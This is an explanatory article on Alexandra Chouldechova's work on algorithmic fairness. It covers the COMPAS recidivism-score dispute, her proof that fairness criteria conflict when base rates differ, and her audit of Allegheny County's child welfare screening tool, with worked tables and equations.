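# Alexandra Chouldechova's research on fairness in COMPAS and child welfare screening

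## Risk scores and the dispute over COMPAS

Alexandra Chouldechova is a statistician who studies whether the scores that public agencies use to predict people's behaviour treat different groups fairly. She was a professor at Carnegie Mellon University's Heinz College from 2014 to 2024 and now works on fairness and accountability at Microsoft Research in New York, according to Microsoft Research's page *Alex Chouldechova*. In *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2017), she examines COMPAS, a score that American courts and prisons use to estimate whether someone will reoffend, and proves that two common tests of fairness conflict. *A case study of algorithm-assisted decision making in child maltreatment hotline screening decisions* (2018), written with colleagues, audits a tool that helps a Pennsylvania county decide which reports of child neglect to investigate.

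The COMPAS paper came out of a public dispute in 2016, when a group of journalists, the company that made the score and three criminologists analyzed the same Florida records and reached opposite conclusions about whether the score was racially biased.

### What a risk assessment tool does

A risk assessment tool is a formula or model that turns records about a person into a score for the chance of a future event. In criminal justice the event is usually recidivism, meaning a new offence or arrest within a fixed period, though some tools predict whether a defendant will miss a court date. Agencies in all 50 American states use such tools to help make decisions about pretrial release, sentencing, supervision, treatment and similar matters, according to Stein, Pranschke and Pasternack's *Using Risk/Needs Assessments in Reentry Services* (2023).

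COMPAS, short for Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions, is a commercial tool that the company Northpointe developed. Severson (2026) describes how it works in *Validation of the COMPAS at the Bernalillo County Metropolitan Detention Center*. The tool draws on 137 questions about criminal history, social environment, personality and attitudes, and different scales use different subsets of the answers. The scale for violent recidivism, for instance, has five inputs: history of violence, history of noncompliance, problems with work or education, current age, and age at first arrest. The software converts each raw result into a score from 1 to 10 by comparing it with a reference population. Scores of 1 to 4 usually count as low risk, 5 to 7 as medium and 8 to 10 as high. Northpointe has published which variables enter each scale but keeps their weights secret,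 so outsiders cannot fully recompute a score. They can still compare scores with what people went on to do, as everyone in the 2016 dispute did.

Courts differ in how much weight they give COMPAS scores. Broward County, Florida, which supplied the disputed records, used them mainly to decide whom to release before trial. In Wisconsin, judges see them at sentencing. The state's Supreme Court ruled in July 2016, in Eric Loomis's case, that judges may consider a COMPAS report but may not let it determine how severe a sentence is, as MPR News reported in *Wisconsin Supreme Court allows offender risk test that considers gender* (2016). Even an advisory score may affect decisions. *Algorithms in Judges' Hands*, a UCLA Law Review study of more than ten thousand Broward court records from before and after the county adopted COMPAS, found that people rated low-risk were much less likely to be sentenced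 to confinement than comparable people had been earlier. This association does not prove that COMPAS caused the change, but it is a reason to care about who is mislabeled.

Northpointe and two other firms took the name equivant in January 2017, according to equivant's *Continuing The Success*. COMPAS is still widely used. According to Severson, hundreds of jurisdictions use it, including the New Mexico jail in the study, which uses it to assign inmates to custody levels. Wisconsin corrections staff completed 29,181 COMPAS assessments in the year to June 2025, according to the Wisconsin Department of Corrections' *Becky Young Recidivism Reduction Annual Report* (2025).

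### Error rates and fairness tests

Suppose a tool scores 100 people, 40 of whom later reoffend. The court picks a cutoff and treats every score above it as high risk. Of the 45 people in the high-risk group, 28 reoffend.

| | Rated low risk | Rated high risk | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did not reoffend | 43 | 17 | 60 |
| Reoffended | 12 | 28 | 40 |
| Total | 55 | 45 | 100 |

Four quantities come out of this invented table:

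- The **base rate** is the share of a group to whom the predicted event happens: 40 of 100, or 40%. Chouldechova's paper calls it prevalence.
- The **positive predictive value** (PPV) is the share of people rated high risk to whom the event happens: 28 of 45, or 62%.
- The **false positive rate** (FPR) is the share rated high risk among people to whom the event does not happen: 17 of 60, or 28%.
- The **false negative rate** (FNR) is the share rated low risk among people to whom the event does happen: 12 of 40, or 30%.

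Dividing the 17 people wrongly rated high risk by the 60 people who did not reoffend gives the FPR, 28%. Dividing the same 17 by the 45 people rated high risk gives the share of high-risk ratings that were wrong, 38%, which is 100% minus the PPV. Much of the COMPAS dispute is about which denominator to use.

Error rates also depend on the cutoff. A court that raises it will wrongly flag fewer people but miss more of those who reoffend.

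A fairness test requires one or more of these figures to be equal across groups. Chouldechova defines four such tests. A score has **calibration** if each value of it corresponds to the same observed rate of the event in every group. For example, if 60% of white defendants with a score of 7 reoffend, then 60% of Black defendants with a 7 must too. **Predictive parity** requires the PPV to be equal across groups at a given cutoff. **Error rate balance** requires both the FPR and the FNR to be equal across groups at a given cutoff. The fourth test, **statistical parity**, requires the tool to rate the same proportion of each group high risk. She writes that it suits hiring or admissions but is hard to justify for predicting recidivism, and she drops it.

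A risk score can be calibrated without satisfying predictive parity, which requires that people labeled "high risk" reoffend at the same rate in each group. Suppose that 50% of people who score 6 reoffend and 70% of those who score 9 do, regardless of group, so the score is calibrated. Suppose also that the cutoff for "high risk" is 5. If the high-risk members of one group are 80 people who score 6 and 20 who score 9, 54% of them will reoffend. If the other group has 20 people who score 6 and 80 who score 9, the figure is 66%.

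### The 2016 investigation and the replies

The dispute began on 23 May 2016, when the newsroom ProPublica published *Machine Bias* (Angwin, Larson and colleagues, 2016), which argued that COMPAS was biased against Black defendants. The article began with two arrests in Broward County. Brisha Borden, an 18-year-old Black woman with juvenile misdemeanours on her record, and a friend had picked up a child's bicycle and scooter worth $80 in all. Vernon Prater, a 41-year-old white man who had served five years in prison for armed robbery and attempted armed robbery, had shoplifted $86.35 worth of tools. COMPAS gave Borden a score of 8 and Prater a score of 3. Two years later, Borden had no new charges, and Prater was serving eight years for stealing electronics from a warehouse. Two cases cannot show that a tool used to score thousands of people is biased, and the article's claim rested on its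 statistics.

ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* sets out how the reporters got them. Through a public records request they obtained the scores of all 18,610 people whom the county had assessed in 2013 and 2014, and they kept the 11,757 assessed before trial. They matched these people to court records by name and date of birth, and found errors in just under 4% of a random sample of 400. A recidivist, for their purposes, was someone with a new arrest within two years, leaving aside traffic tickets and arrests for missing a hearing. (The outcome is therefore arrest, which depends on the police as well as on the person.) They counted any score above 4 as high risk, because Northpointe's own guide for practitioners says that supervision agencies take more interest in medium and high scores than in low ones. For the 6,150 Black and white defendants with two years of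 follow-up, the results were these:

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Not rearrested: rated low risk | 990 | 1,139 |
| Not rearrested: rated high risk | 805 | 349 |
| Rearrested: rated low risk | 532 | 461 |
| Rearrested: rated high risk | 1,369 | 505 |
| Base rate | 51% | 39% |
| FPR | 44.85% | 23.45% |
| FNR | 27.99% | 47.72% |
| PPV | 63% | 59% |

Among defendants who were not rearrested, COMPAS had rated Black defendants high risk nearly twice as often as white defendants. White defendants who were rearrested were more likely than their Black counterparts to have been rated low risk, and almost half of them had been. ProPublica also ran a regression controlling for prior crimes, age, gender and later recidivism, and reported that Black defendants were still 45% more likely to get a higher score.

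Northpointe responded with a 37-page critique, arguing mainly that ProPublica had neglected base rates and compared the wrong errors. The company instead checked how many people rated high-risk went on to reoffend. Chouldechova recounts that, on this measure, it showed that COMPAS satisfies predictive parity at the cutoffs of interest. ProPublica's own table largely supports this. Among defendants rated high-risk, 63% of Black defendants and 59% of white defendants reoffended (the PPVs), a small gap that supports neither ProPublica's account nor its simple opposite.

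The company also objected to the cutoff, saying that grouping medium scores with high ones inflated the false positives. This objection was weaker because, as ProPublica's *Technical Response to Northpointe* points out, the disparity grew when only scores of 8 and above were counted as high risk. At that cutoff, Black defendants who did not reoffend were three times as likely as white ones to be rated high risk.

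ProPublica also misinterpreted likelihood ratios in that response. It had computed them by dividing the share of recidivists rated high risk by the share of non-recidivists rated high risk, which gave 2.23 for white defendants and 1.61 for Black defendants. It concluded that a white defendant with a higher score is more likely to reoffend than a Black defendant with one. But a likelihood ratio gives only the factor by which a high rating multiplies a group's starting odds of reoffending. Black defendants in Broward started from higher odds, and ProPublica's table shows a higher PPV for them (63%) than for white defendants (59%).

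A second rebuttal, by the criminologists Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp, appeared in the journal *Federal Probation* in September 2016 under the title *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*. They said they were not advocating for COMPAS and did not endorse risk assessment at sentencing. They feared that a faulty study would turn policymakers away from actuarial tools, which in their reading of decades of research predict better than professional judgement alone. They also held that the professional standards for educational and psychological testing already provided a proper way to check for bias, under which a test is biased if the same score means different things for different groups.

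They put 5,278 of ProPublica's Black and white defendants through that test. Using logistic regression, they predicted rearrest from age, gender, race and COMPAS score. With the score in the model, race added nothing statistically significant, and neither did an interaction term that would have let the score work differently for each race. The raw rearrest rates are easier to read:

| COMPAS category | White defendants rearrested | Black defendants rearrested |
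|---|---|---|
| Low | 29% | 35% |
| Medium | 53% | 56% |
| High | 73% | 75% |

COMPAS also ranked people about equally well within each race. In pairs of defendants of the same race, one later rearrested and one not, it gave the rearrested defendant the higher score about 70% of the time for Black defendants and 69% for white defendants. The score is roughly calibrated. The largest departure from calibration is the six-point gap in the low category, where the rating slightly understated the risk of Black defendants relative to white ones.

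Flores and colleagues also objected that Northpointe built the recidivism scales for people on probation or parole, while ProPublica tested them on people awaiting trial. That is true, but Broward County was giving those scales to people awaiting trial, and ProPublica examined the tool as the county used it. They also called it a false dichotomy to split a three-level score into "high" and "low". But the decision to hold or release someone is also binary, and they found the same pattern as ProPublica with either way of splitting the levels. With medium scores counted as high risk, the false positive rates were 42% for Black defendants and 22% for white defendants. With medium scores counted as low risk, they were 14% and 5%.

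They wrote that racial differences in the base rates of rearrest reflect the behaviour of defendants and of the justice system, and are not a sign of bias in the test. That is a fair statement about the test, but they also granted that policing patterns may be biased against poor minorities. If police arrest Black people more readily for the same conduct, a score can be perfectly calibrated to arrests and still overstate how much crime Black defendants commit.

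*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) showed that ProPublica had kept too many recidivists in its two-year file. Correcting the mistake lowers the overall recidivism rate from 45.1% to 36.2%, which means the PPVs of 63% and 59% above are too high. ProPublica's headline finding still holds because the false positive and false negative rates barely change. Each is calculated only among people with the same outcome, so it does not depend on how many recidivists the file contains.

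No one in the dispute had refuted anyone else's main figure. ProPublica and Northpointe both calculated correctly, but they used different denominators. COMPAS rated 805 Black defendants high risk who were not rearrested. They were 45% of all Black defendants who were not rearrested, and 37% of all Black defendants rated high risk. The corresponding 349 white defendants were 23% of those not rearrested and 41% of those rated high risk. ProPublica used the first percentage, by which Black defendants were nearly twice as badly off as white defendants. Northpointe used the second, by which white defendants were slightly worse off.

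The false positive rate (FPR) matters to a defendant who will not reoffend, because it is the chance of being labeled high-risk anyway. A judge cannot know who will reoffend, and so needs the positive predictive value (PPV), the chance that a defendant labeled high-risk will do so. Calibration, which Flores and colleagues tested, gives the judge similar information for each individual score.

Chouldechova analyzed the same Broward data and found that COMPAS was approximately calibrated and had predictive parity at cutoffs of 4 and higher, but that its error rates were unequal across the whole range of cutoffs. This might have been a flaw in one company's product, which a competitor could fix. Or it might have followed from the difference in base rates, which were 51% in one group and 39% in the other. That would raise the question of whether any score could pass every test at once.

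## The 2017 proof that fairness tests conflict

Chouldechova proved that when two groups have different base rates, a score with equal positive predictive values must have unequal false positive rates, unequal false negative rates, or both. No competing tool could therefore have equalized all three. The proof takes a few lines of arithmetic on the four cells of the table of predictions and outcomes. It doesn't depend on how the ratings are produced, so it applies to a judge working from instinct as well as to software.

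### The equation

Take a group of N people with base rate p, so that pN of them reoffend and (1 − p)N do not. The true positives are the reoffenders whom the tool does not miss:

True positives = (1 − FNR) × pN

For each correct high-risk rating there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones:

False positives = true positives × (1 − PPV)/PPV

Dividing the false positives by the (1 − p)N people who did not reoffend gives the FPR, and N cancels out:

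**FPR = [p/(1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV)/PPV] × (1 − FNR)**

If two groups have the same PPV and the same FNR, their FPRs can differ only because of p/(1 − p), the odds of reoffending, and the group with the higher odds has the higher FPR. The table below uses the paper's base rates for Broward County. It gives both groups a PPV of 59.1%, the observed figure for white defendants, and an invented FNR of 40%.

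| Per 1,000 people | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffend | 510 | 390 |
| Reoffend and rated high risk | 306 | 234 |
| Do not reoffend | 490 | 610 |
| Do not reoffend but rated high risk | 212 | 162 |
| FPR | 43% | 27% |

The conflict has two exceptions, apart from a useless tool that never flags a reoffender. If the base rates are equal, the error rates can be equal too. If the tool produces no false positives, both FPRs are zero, and it can still miss the same share of reoffenders in each group.

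The equation also gives a rough idea of how much of COMPAS's disparity came from base rates. With equal PPVs and equal FNRs, the Black FPR would be 1.63 times the white one, matching the ratio of the two groups' odds of reoffending. The actual ratio was 1.9. COMPAS also missed fewer Black reoffenders than white ones (28% against 48%), and at a given PPV, a tool that catches more of a group's reoffenders also wrongly flags more of the group's other members. Some imbalance was therefore unavoidable once the PPVs were equal, but the proof does not show that it had to be this large.

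### From error rates to sentences

Chouldechova's second result shows that when a high-risk rating brings a harsher penalty, it can lead to disparate impact, which she defines as unintended and disproportionate harm to one group. She stresses that fairness is a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one.

Her model is a very simple sentencing rule. Defendants rated high risk get the maximum penalty, t_max, and everyone else gets the minimum, t_min. (Equation 3.1 in the February 2017 text prints these the wrong way round. The proof in its appendix has them right, as does Chouldechova's first draft of October 2016.) The average penalty in any set of defendants is therefore t_min plus (t_max − t_min) times the share of them rated high risk. Among people who do not reoffend, that share is the FPR. Subtracting the white average from the Black average gives:

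Gap among non-reoffenders = (t_max − t_min) × (FPR_b − FPR_w)

Among people who do reoffend, the share rated high risk is 1 − FNR, so:

Gap among reoffenders = (t_max − t_min) × (FNR_w − FNR_b)

If a high-risk rating added 12 months to a sentence, then at COMPAS's error rates in Broward County, Black defendants who would not reoffend would serve an average of 2.6 months more than white defendants who would not. Among defendants who would reoffend, Black defendants would serve an average of 2.4 months more than white defendants.

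Chouldechova found that the gap in false positives persisted among defendants with few prior offences, including those charged only with misdemeanours. She also ran logistic regressions on the defendants who did not reoffend. With race as the only predictor, the odds of a high-risk rating were 2.6 times as high for Black defendants as for white ones. After she adjusted for age, sex, number of priors and severity of charge, they were 1.72 times as high. Race is not an input to COMPAS. The remaining difference may reflect other questionnaire answers that differ by race, since the regression leaves out most of what the questionnaire covers.

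To see what the gap might look like in practice, she applied Pennsylvania's sentencing ranges to the Broward defendants. She tried the all-or-nothing rule and one that raises the sentence in equal steps with each point of the score. Under both, the hypothetical sentences were longer on average for Black defendants than for white defendants with the same outcome, except for the most serious charges, where there were too few defendants to tell. She assumed the same prior record for everyone because she could not compute Pennsylvania's measure of it from the Florida data.

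### Which test to give up

The designer of a tool cannot choose the base rates but has some choice about which of the other quantities to let differ. Chouldechova sets out three options:

1. Keep the PPVs and FPRs equal, and let the FNRs differ.
2. Keep the PPVs and FNRs equal, and let the FPRs differ.
3. Keep both error rates equal, and let the PPVs differ.

If the Black PPV is held at the white value of 59.1%, lowering the Black FPR to the white level raises the Black FNR to about 70%, so the tool would miss most of the Black defendants who go on to reoffend. In the 12-month example, the gap among non-reoffenders would disappear, but white reoffenders would serve roughly two and a half months more than Black reoffenders. If the FNRs are equalised instead, by raising the Black rate to the white level of 48%, the equation still gives a Black FPR of about 38%, against 23% for white defendants.

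This is why Chouldechova thinks that giving up predictive parity may be the best option in some cases. A court could do it by setting a different cutoff for each race, but a judge would then need to know a defendant's race to know what "high risk" meant. For Black defendants to have the same error rates as white defendants, their PPV would have to be about 70%, compared with 59% for white defendants. Equal error rates overall also wouldn't guarantee equal error rates within smaller groups, such as first-time offenders. In her 2016 draft, Chouldechova notes that someone has to decide how finely to divide defendants when checking.

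Chouldechova advises repairing such tools and making sure that they do not cause disparate impact in the setting where an agency uses them. She does not conclude that courts should stop using them. She ends the paper by citing a large literature in which statistical instruments tend to predict better than professionals, and research on racial bias in human decisions.

### Two other proofs from 2016

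Two other teams reached similar results at about the same time. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) proved the more general one in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, using probability scores without a cutoff. They require strict calibration, meaning, for example, that 30% of the people in each group with a score of 0.3 must reoffend. They also require that the average score for reoffenders be the same in both groups, and that the same hold for non-reoffenders.

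In their proof, let x be the average score of non-reoffenders and y the average score of reoffenders. Calibration implies that the scores in a group add up to the number of its members who reoffend. Dividing by the size of the group gives (1 − p)x + py = p, where p is the group's base rate. This is a straight line in x and y. Each group has its own line, and if the base rates differ, the lines cross only at x = 0 and y = 1, where every non-reoffender scores 0 and every reoffender scores 1. All three conditions can therefore hold only with equal base rates or perfect prediction. Chouldechova's exception is a little wider, since it allows a tool to miss reoffenders as long as it never wrongly flags anyone.

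Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2016) presented the other proof in a *Washington Post* article, *A computer program used for bail and sentencing decisions was labeled biased*. They assumed that people in each risk category reoffend at the same rate regardless of race. This assumption is stronger than predictive parity because it covers the low-risk category as well as the high-risk one. The conclusion is also stronger because it establishes the direction of the imbalance. The group with the higher base rate must have a larger share of its members, and of its non-reoffenders, rated high risk.

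### Do unequal error rates show unfairness?

These proofs do not show that error rates should be equal. The philosopher Brian Hedden argued in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* (2021) that they need not be, using a thought experiment about people in two rooms who each hold a coin of known bias. An algorithm reads the bias and predicts heads whenever heads is more likely than tails. Suppose one room has twelve coins that land heads 75% of the time and eight that do so 12.5% of the time. The other has ten coins at 60% and ten at 40%. Half the flips in each room come up heads on average, so the base rates are equal. Yet the expected FPR is 30% in the first room and 40% in the second, and the PPVs and FNRs differ as well. The algorithm does not seem to have wronged anyone, since it used each person's true odds and applied the same rule to all. Hedden concludes that, of the statistical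 criteria he considers, only calibration within groups could be a requirement of fairness.

Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, make a related argument about real decisions. If a court detains everyone whose risk is above 25%, it holds all defendants to one standard. The FPR, however, depends on how risk is distributed across the whole group, including people nowhere near the line. Two of their examples show how misleading it can be:

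- Suppose that prosecutors start charging more Black people with minor drug offences, and that courts release these low-risk defendants before trial. The Black FPR falls, because there are now more non-reoffenders to divide by, although the policy has arguably hurt Black people.
- A designer can lower the Black FPR by throwing away information about Black defendants. In the Broward data, the FPRs became equal only when the scores for Black defendants were so poor that they ranked a reoffender above a non-reoffender 57% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

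Equalising false positive rates with separate cutoffs has drawbacks too. *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness* (Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues, 2017) estimated them for a rule that detains 30% of Broward defendants. A single cutoff would detain 32% of the Black defendants who would not commit a violent crime and 14% of the white ones. Equalising these rates would raise violent crime by released defendants by an estimated 7%, and 14% of the people detained would be there only because of the fairness rule. The estimate gives all detentions equal weight and all violent crimes equal weight, and it ignores long-term effects.

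These arguments are convincing against ProPublica's inference that unequal error rates show the tool is biased. They are much weaker against Chouldechova, whose sentencing model concerns the burden that a penalty places on people who would not have reoffended. That burden exists even if the score is well designed. The coin example also assumes that the algorithm's scores match everyone's true odds, which COMPAS scores do not. Calibration is a weak safeguard when scores don't match the true odds. Corbett-Davies and Goel point out that a bank could score applicants by postcode alone, ignoring their income and credit history, and refuse nearly all Black applicants with a perfectly calibrated score.

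Policy changes can also reduce the burden without changing the score. In their *Washington Post* article, Corbett-Davies and colleagues defended calibration but argued that the unequal errors create an obligation to look for other policies, such as electronic monitoring in place of money bail. In Chouldechova's formulas, a milder penalty for a high-risk rating reduces t_max − t_min, which shrinks both gaps.

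*The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues, 2023), the expanded version of the critique, recommends judging an algorithm by its consequences instead of by any formal test. A 2019 Idaho bill cited in the paper would have written one such test into law by requiring pretrial risk tools to have equal error rates across groups, but it did not pass.

### Nearly passing every test

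Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023) give a more practical reply in *The Possibility of Fairness*, which is that nobody needs exact equality. They argue that an agency may well be satisfied if its FPRs differ by 2, 5 or even 10 percentage points. With a small tolerance, they find that many possible models have nearly equal FPRs, FNRs and PPVs, even when base rates differ moderately.

Chouldechova's equation supports this for Broward County. If white defendants keep an FPR of 23%, an FNR of 48% and a PPV of 59%, the equation allows Black defendants an FPR of 28%, an FNR of 53% and a PPV of 64%, so that no gap is larger than about five points. COMPAS's actual gaps in the two error rates were around 20 points. Chouldechova had similarly remarked that allowing even a small difference in PPV makes a large range of error rates possible.

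Whether a real tool could achieve approximate equality depends on how well it predicts for each group. A court using COMPAS would probably still need a higher cutoff for Black defendants, so the objection to separate standards remains. Corbett-Davies and colleagues say that the spirit of their critique extends to approximate equality. A five-point gap also means 50 more people wrongly rated high risk for every 1,000 who would not reoffend.

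Kleinberg and colleagues had proved that a score can nearly meet their three conditions only if base rates are nearly equal or prediction is nearly perfect. Bell's result is compatible with this, because a 12-point difference in base rates may be close enough to equal for a five-point tolerance. Elzayn and Goldin (2026), in *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness*, make the relationship exact for any score that is calibrated over the whole population. They show that a weighted sum of miscalibration between groups and differences in average score among people with the same outcome equals the score's mean squared error multiplied by a measure of how unevenly the outcome is distributed between the groups. That measure is one group's share of the reoffenders minus its share of the non-reoffenders. In ProPublica's data, Black defendants were 66% of those rearrested and 55% of the rest,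 a difference of about 0.12.

An adjustment that leaves accuracy unchanged can therefore only move unfairness from one test to another, while a more accurate score reduces the total. However, disparities against the two groups can offset each other in that total, so a small total does not guarantee that each gap is small.

Penn and Patty (2026), in *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior*, question the assumption that base rates are fixed. If people respond to penalties, an institution can equalise the error rates by partly randomising its ratings, then adjust the penalties for each group until both groups offend at the same rate. Predictive parity and error rate balance then both hold. However, people with the same rating may face different penalties depending on their group. Fines that scale with income are one loose precedent, but American courts would treat criminal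 penalties set by race as suspect, as they do any explicit use of race by government.

### What the Broward data measure

The analysis so far uses rearrest to measure reoffending, which Chouldechova names as a key limitation of her paper. In the FBI statistics she cites, American police cleared only 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes, so some people counted as non-reoffenders probably did reoffend.

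An extreme case shows how much unequal policing could matter. If 60% of each group reoffended, and police arrested 85% of the Black reoffenders and 65% of the white ones, the rearrest rates would be 51% and 39%, as in Broward County. But the true base rates would be equal, and a tool that predicted reoffending rather than rearrest could pass both tests. The ProPublica data can't rule out this case, or a true difference larger than the recorded one.

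Chouldechova returned to the problem with the statistician Riccardo Fogliato and others. *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels* (2020) showed that even a small racial bias in arrest records can cast doubt on an audit's conclusions. Researchers often try to avoid the problem by counting only arrests for violent crimes, because they believe police discretion matters less there. *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense* (2021) tested that belief on police records of violent offences from 16 states between 2007 and 2016. The racial gap in the likelihood of arrest varied in size and direction with the characteristics of the crime, so auditors cannot apply a single correction.

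The Broward file also contains too many recidivists, a problem Matias Barenstein identified in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*. ProPublica dropped people it could not follow for two years unless they had already been rearrested. Chouldechova used the same file, so her base rates of 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants are too high. If the surplus was proportionally the same in both groups, the corrected rates are roughly 42% and 31%. Her argument still holds, because removing the same proportion of recidivists from each group does not change the ratio between the groups' odds of recidivism. The PPVs fall to roughly 54% and 50%, so nearly half of the people COMPAS rated high risk were not rearrested within two years.

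## Auditing Allegheny County's child welfare screening tool

The Allegheny Family Screening Tool (AFST) predicts whether a child will enter foster care, which, like an arrest, depends partly on officials' decisions. Hotline staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, have used it since August 2016 to help choose which reports of neglect to investigate. A team led by Rhema Vaithianathan of Auckland University of Technology designed the original version, without Chouldechova. Chouldechova, Putnam-Hornstein and colleagues (2018) audited the tool later, during a redesign, in *A case study of algorithm-assisted decision making in child maltreatment hotline screening*. This was an audit by insiders, since Vaithianathan and another of the original designers co-wrote the paper.

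### From a call to a decision

Pennsylvania law requires the county to investigate allegations of abuse or severe neglect, whatever the score. These made up 17% of reports in 2015, according to Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Developing Predictive Risk Models to Support Child Maltreatment Hotline Screening Decisions* (2019). Staff can screen any other report in, which means opening an investigation, or screen it out, which means closing it without one. From April 2010 to May 2016 they screened out 52% of these discretionary reports. With the tool, a decision goes like this:

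1. A call screener notes the allegation and looks up the family in the county's records.
2. The screener rates the risk to the child and the child's present safety, each on a three-point scale.
3. The screener runs the AFST, which displays a score from 1 to 20.
4. The screener consults a supervisor, and in some cases a worker visits the home before they decide.
5. If they screen the report in, an investigator who does not see the score looks into the family and decides whether to offer services. Some of these children later enter foster care.

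The county's records cover jail, juvenile probation, welfare benefits, and mental health and addiction treatment. Reading them for everyone named in a report could take hours, and screeners used them inconsistently. Reviews of child deaths and near-deaths found many families that the hotline had screened out several times, each time for a defensible reason.

The first AFST was a logistic regression, a formula that multiplies each feature of a case by a weight and converts the sum into a probability. The developers picked 71 features from more than 800. The formula estimated the chance that a child would enter foster care within two years if the county investigated. A score of 20 put the child in the riskiest 5%, a score of 19 in the next 5%, and so on. The scores are unevenly spaced in risk, so two children who both score 19 can differ more in estimated risk than a child who scores 6 and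 a child who scores 10.

A score of 18 or more triggered a "mandatory" screen-in, which a supervisor could override. Each report received the highest score of any child named in it, which is presumably why the flag would have covered 24% of past reports rather than 15%. Children were placed in foster care within two years in 22% of the flagged cases, compared with 2% of those in the lowest risk category. Before they had the tool, staff screened out a quarter of the cases it would have flagged and screened in about a quarter of those in the lowest category.

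The developers chose placement in foster care as the outcome to predict because no record reliably measures maltreatment. Deaths and near-deaths were too rare to model, and official findings of neglect meant little for most discretionary reports. Placement is a recorded event that usually signals serious concern. Hotline staff do not decide placements, which limits their ability to make the tool's predictions come true by acting on them. They still have some influence, because screening in a report starts the investigation that can lead to placement.

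The developers checked the score against records from Pittsburgh's children's hospital to see whether it tracked harm and not only official decisions. The hospital had treated 3.14% of children with the top score of 20 for injuries from physical assault, compared with 0.18% of those who scored 1. Children who scored 20 were only 1.4 times as likely as those who scored 1 to have been treated for accidental falls. This suggests the score does track harm, but the comparison includes injuries from before the report as well as after it, and an earlier injury may have prompted the report.

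The model does not use the allegation, so the score would be the same whether a caller described a toddler alone in a house or complained about dirty clothes. The developers intended the screener to judge the present incident and the tool to summarise the family's history. Because the score leaves out the allegation, Chouldechova and her co-authors ruled out automating the decision.

### Two errors in the accuracy figures

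The audit found that the developers had overstated the tool's accuracy. They had tested it in the usual way, by fitting the model to 70% of the records and checking its predictions on the other 30%. But each record was one child in one report, and they had split the records at random, so one sibling could land in the training data and another in the test data. Siblings often enter foster care together, so the developers were partly testing the model on families it had been trained on. They had also chosen the 71 features using all the data, including the test records.

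The audit team split the data again so that no child or report appeared in both the training and test sets, and held out 14,417 records for testing. The deployed formula had already drawn on the test data, so they built a copy by repeating the feature selection on the training records alone. They measured accuracy by AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen child who entered foster care had a higher score than a randomly chosen child who did not. It ranges from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for perfect ranking.

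| Model | AUC first reported | AUC in the audit |
|---|---|---|
| Original regression (a copy in the audit) | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| Random forest | 0.88 | 0.77 |
| XGBoost | – | 0.80 |

Random forests and XGBoost both combine many decision trees, so they can capture more complicated patterns than a regression can. This is probably why the random forest's figure fell so far, since a model that flexible can come close to identifying a particular family. The errors made the proposed replacement look much better than it was, but they did not change anyone's score, and the authors write that finding them earlier would not have affected the decision to deploy the tool.

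For the redesign, the team planned to lower the mandatory cutoff to 16, which covers the riskiest 25%. At that cutoff, the copy flagged 54% of the children who entered foster care within two years and 20% of those who did not. XGBoost, the best model, flagged 61% and 19%. About 13% of children in investigated reports entered foster care, so these rates imply that roughly 29% of the children flagged by the copy and 32% of those flagged by XGBoost did so.

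### What the racial gap at score 20 means

The audit's main fairness test was calibration. Among investigated children who received a score of 20 from the copy of the model, 50% of Black children and 30% of white children entered foster care. A white child with a 20 had about the same chance of placement as a Black child with an 18. Taken at face value, this means the model overstated white children's risk relative to Black children's, the opposite of what many people feared. The random forest was also miscalibrated at high scores, though it did better at low ones. Chouldechova and her coauthors were still looking for the cause and said they might recalibrate the scores within each racial group.

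This reading assumes that placement measures danger equally well for both groups. Suppose that 30% of the children who score 20 in each group are in serious danger, and the county removes all of them. Suppose it removes another 20% of the Black children with that score but leaves white children in the same circumstances at home. The placement rates would then be 50% and 30%, even though the score had ranked both groups correctly by danger. Recalibrating the score to match placement would raise Black children's scores relative to white children's and build the county's bias into the tool. The placement data cannot distinguish this case from one in which the Black children really were in more danger.

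At the proposed cutoff of 16, the copy's false positive rate was notably higher for mixed-race children than for other groups. Chouldechova's 2017 proof implies that even a calibrated tool would have shown some imbalance in error rates, because placement rates differ by race. A false positive also means something different here than in a courtroom, because a family may need help even if the child never enters foster care. An investigation that does not end in placement is therefore not necessarily a mistake.

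### Objections that perfect prediction would not answer

To separate complaints about a model's errors from other complaints, Chouldechova and colleagues propose an "oracle test". Imagine an oracle that knows with certainty which children will enter foster care. Any objection that remains is not about accuracy, and a better model will not answer it. They give four examples:

- **The wrong target.** Placement may stand in for severe maltreatment better in some groups than in others. The oracle would predict it perfectly all the same.
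- **Missing considerations.** An agency cares about more than placement. A forecast of placement may be a poor guide to which families should receive services, for instance.
- **No reasons.** The oracle gives an answer without an explanation. A simple regression is only a little better, because its weights describe correlations and not causes.
- **No remedy.** Knowing that a child will enter foster care if nothing changes does not tell a social worker whether any service would prevent it.

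Under this test, the calibration gap at score 20 would disappear because an oracle predicts placement perfectly, but it would still be unclear whether placement means the same thing for Black and white children.

Before launch, the county commissioned an ethical review from Tim Dare, a philosopher at the University of Auckland, and Eileen Gambrill, a social welfare scholar at Berkeley. In *Ethical Analysis*, Dare and Gambrill (2017) argue that the tool should be judged against the alternatives, since screeners already make these decisions with errors and biases of their own. They accept that families cannot meaningfully consent to this use of their records. But they think it matters that the county runs the tool only after someone has reported a concern, not on every child at birth, and they assume that a diligent screener could already have looked up the same information.

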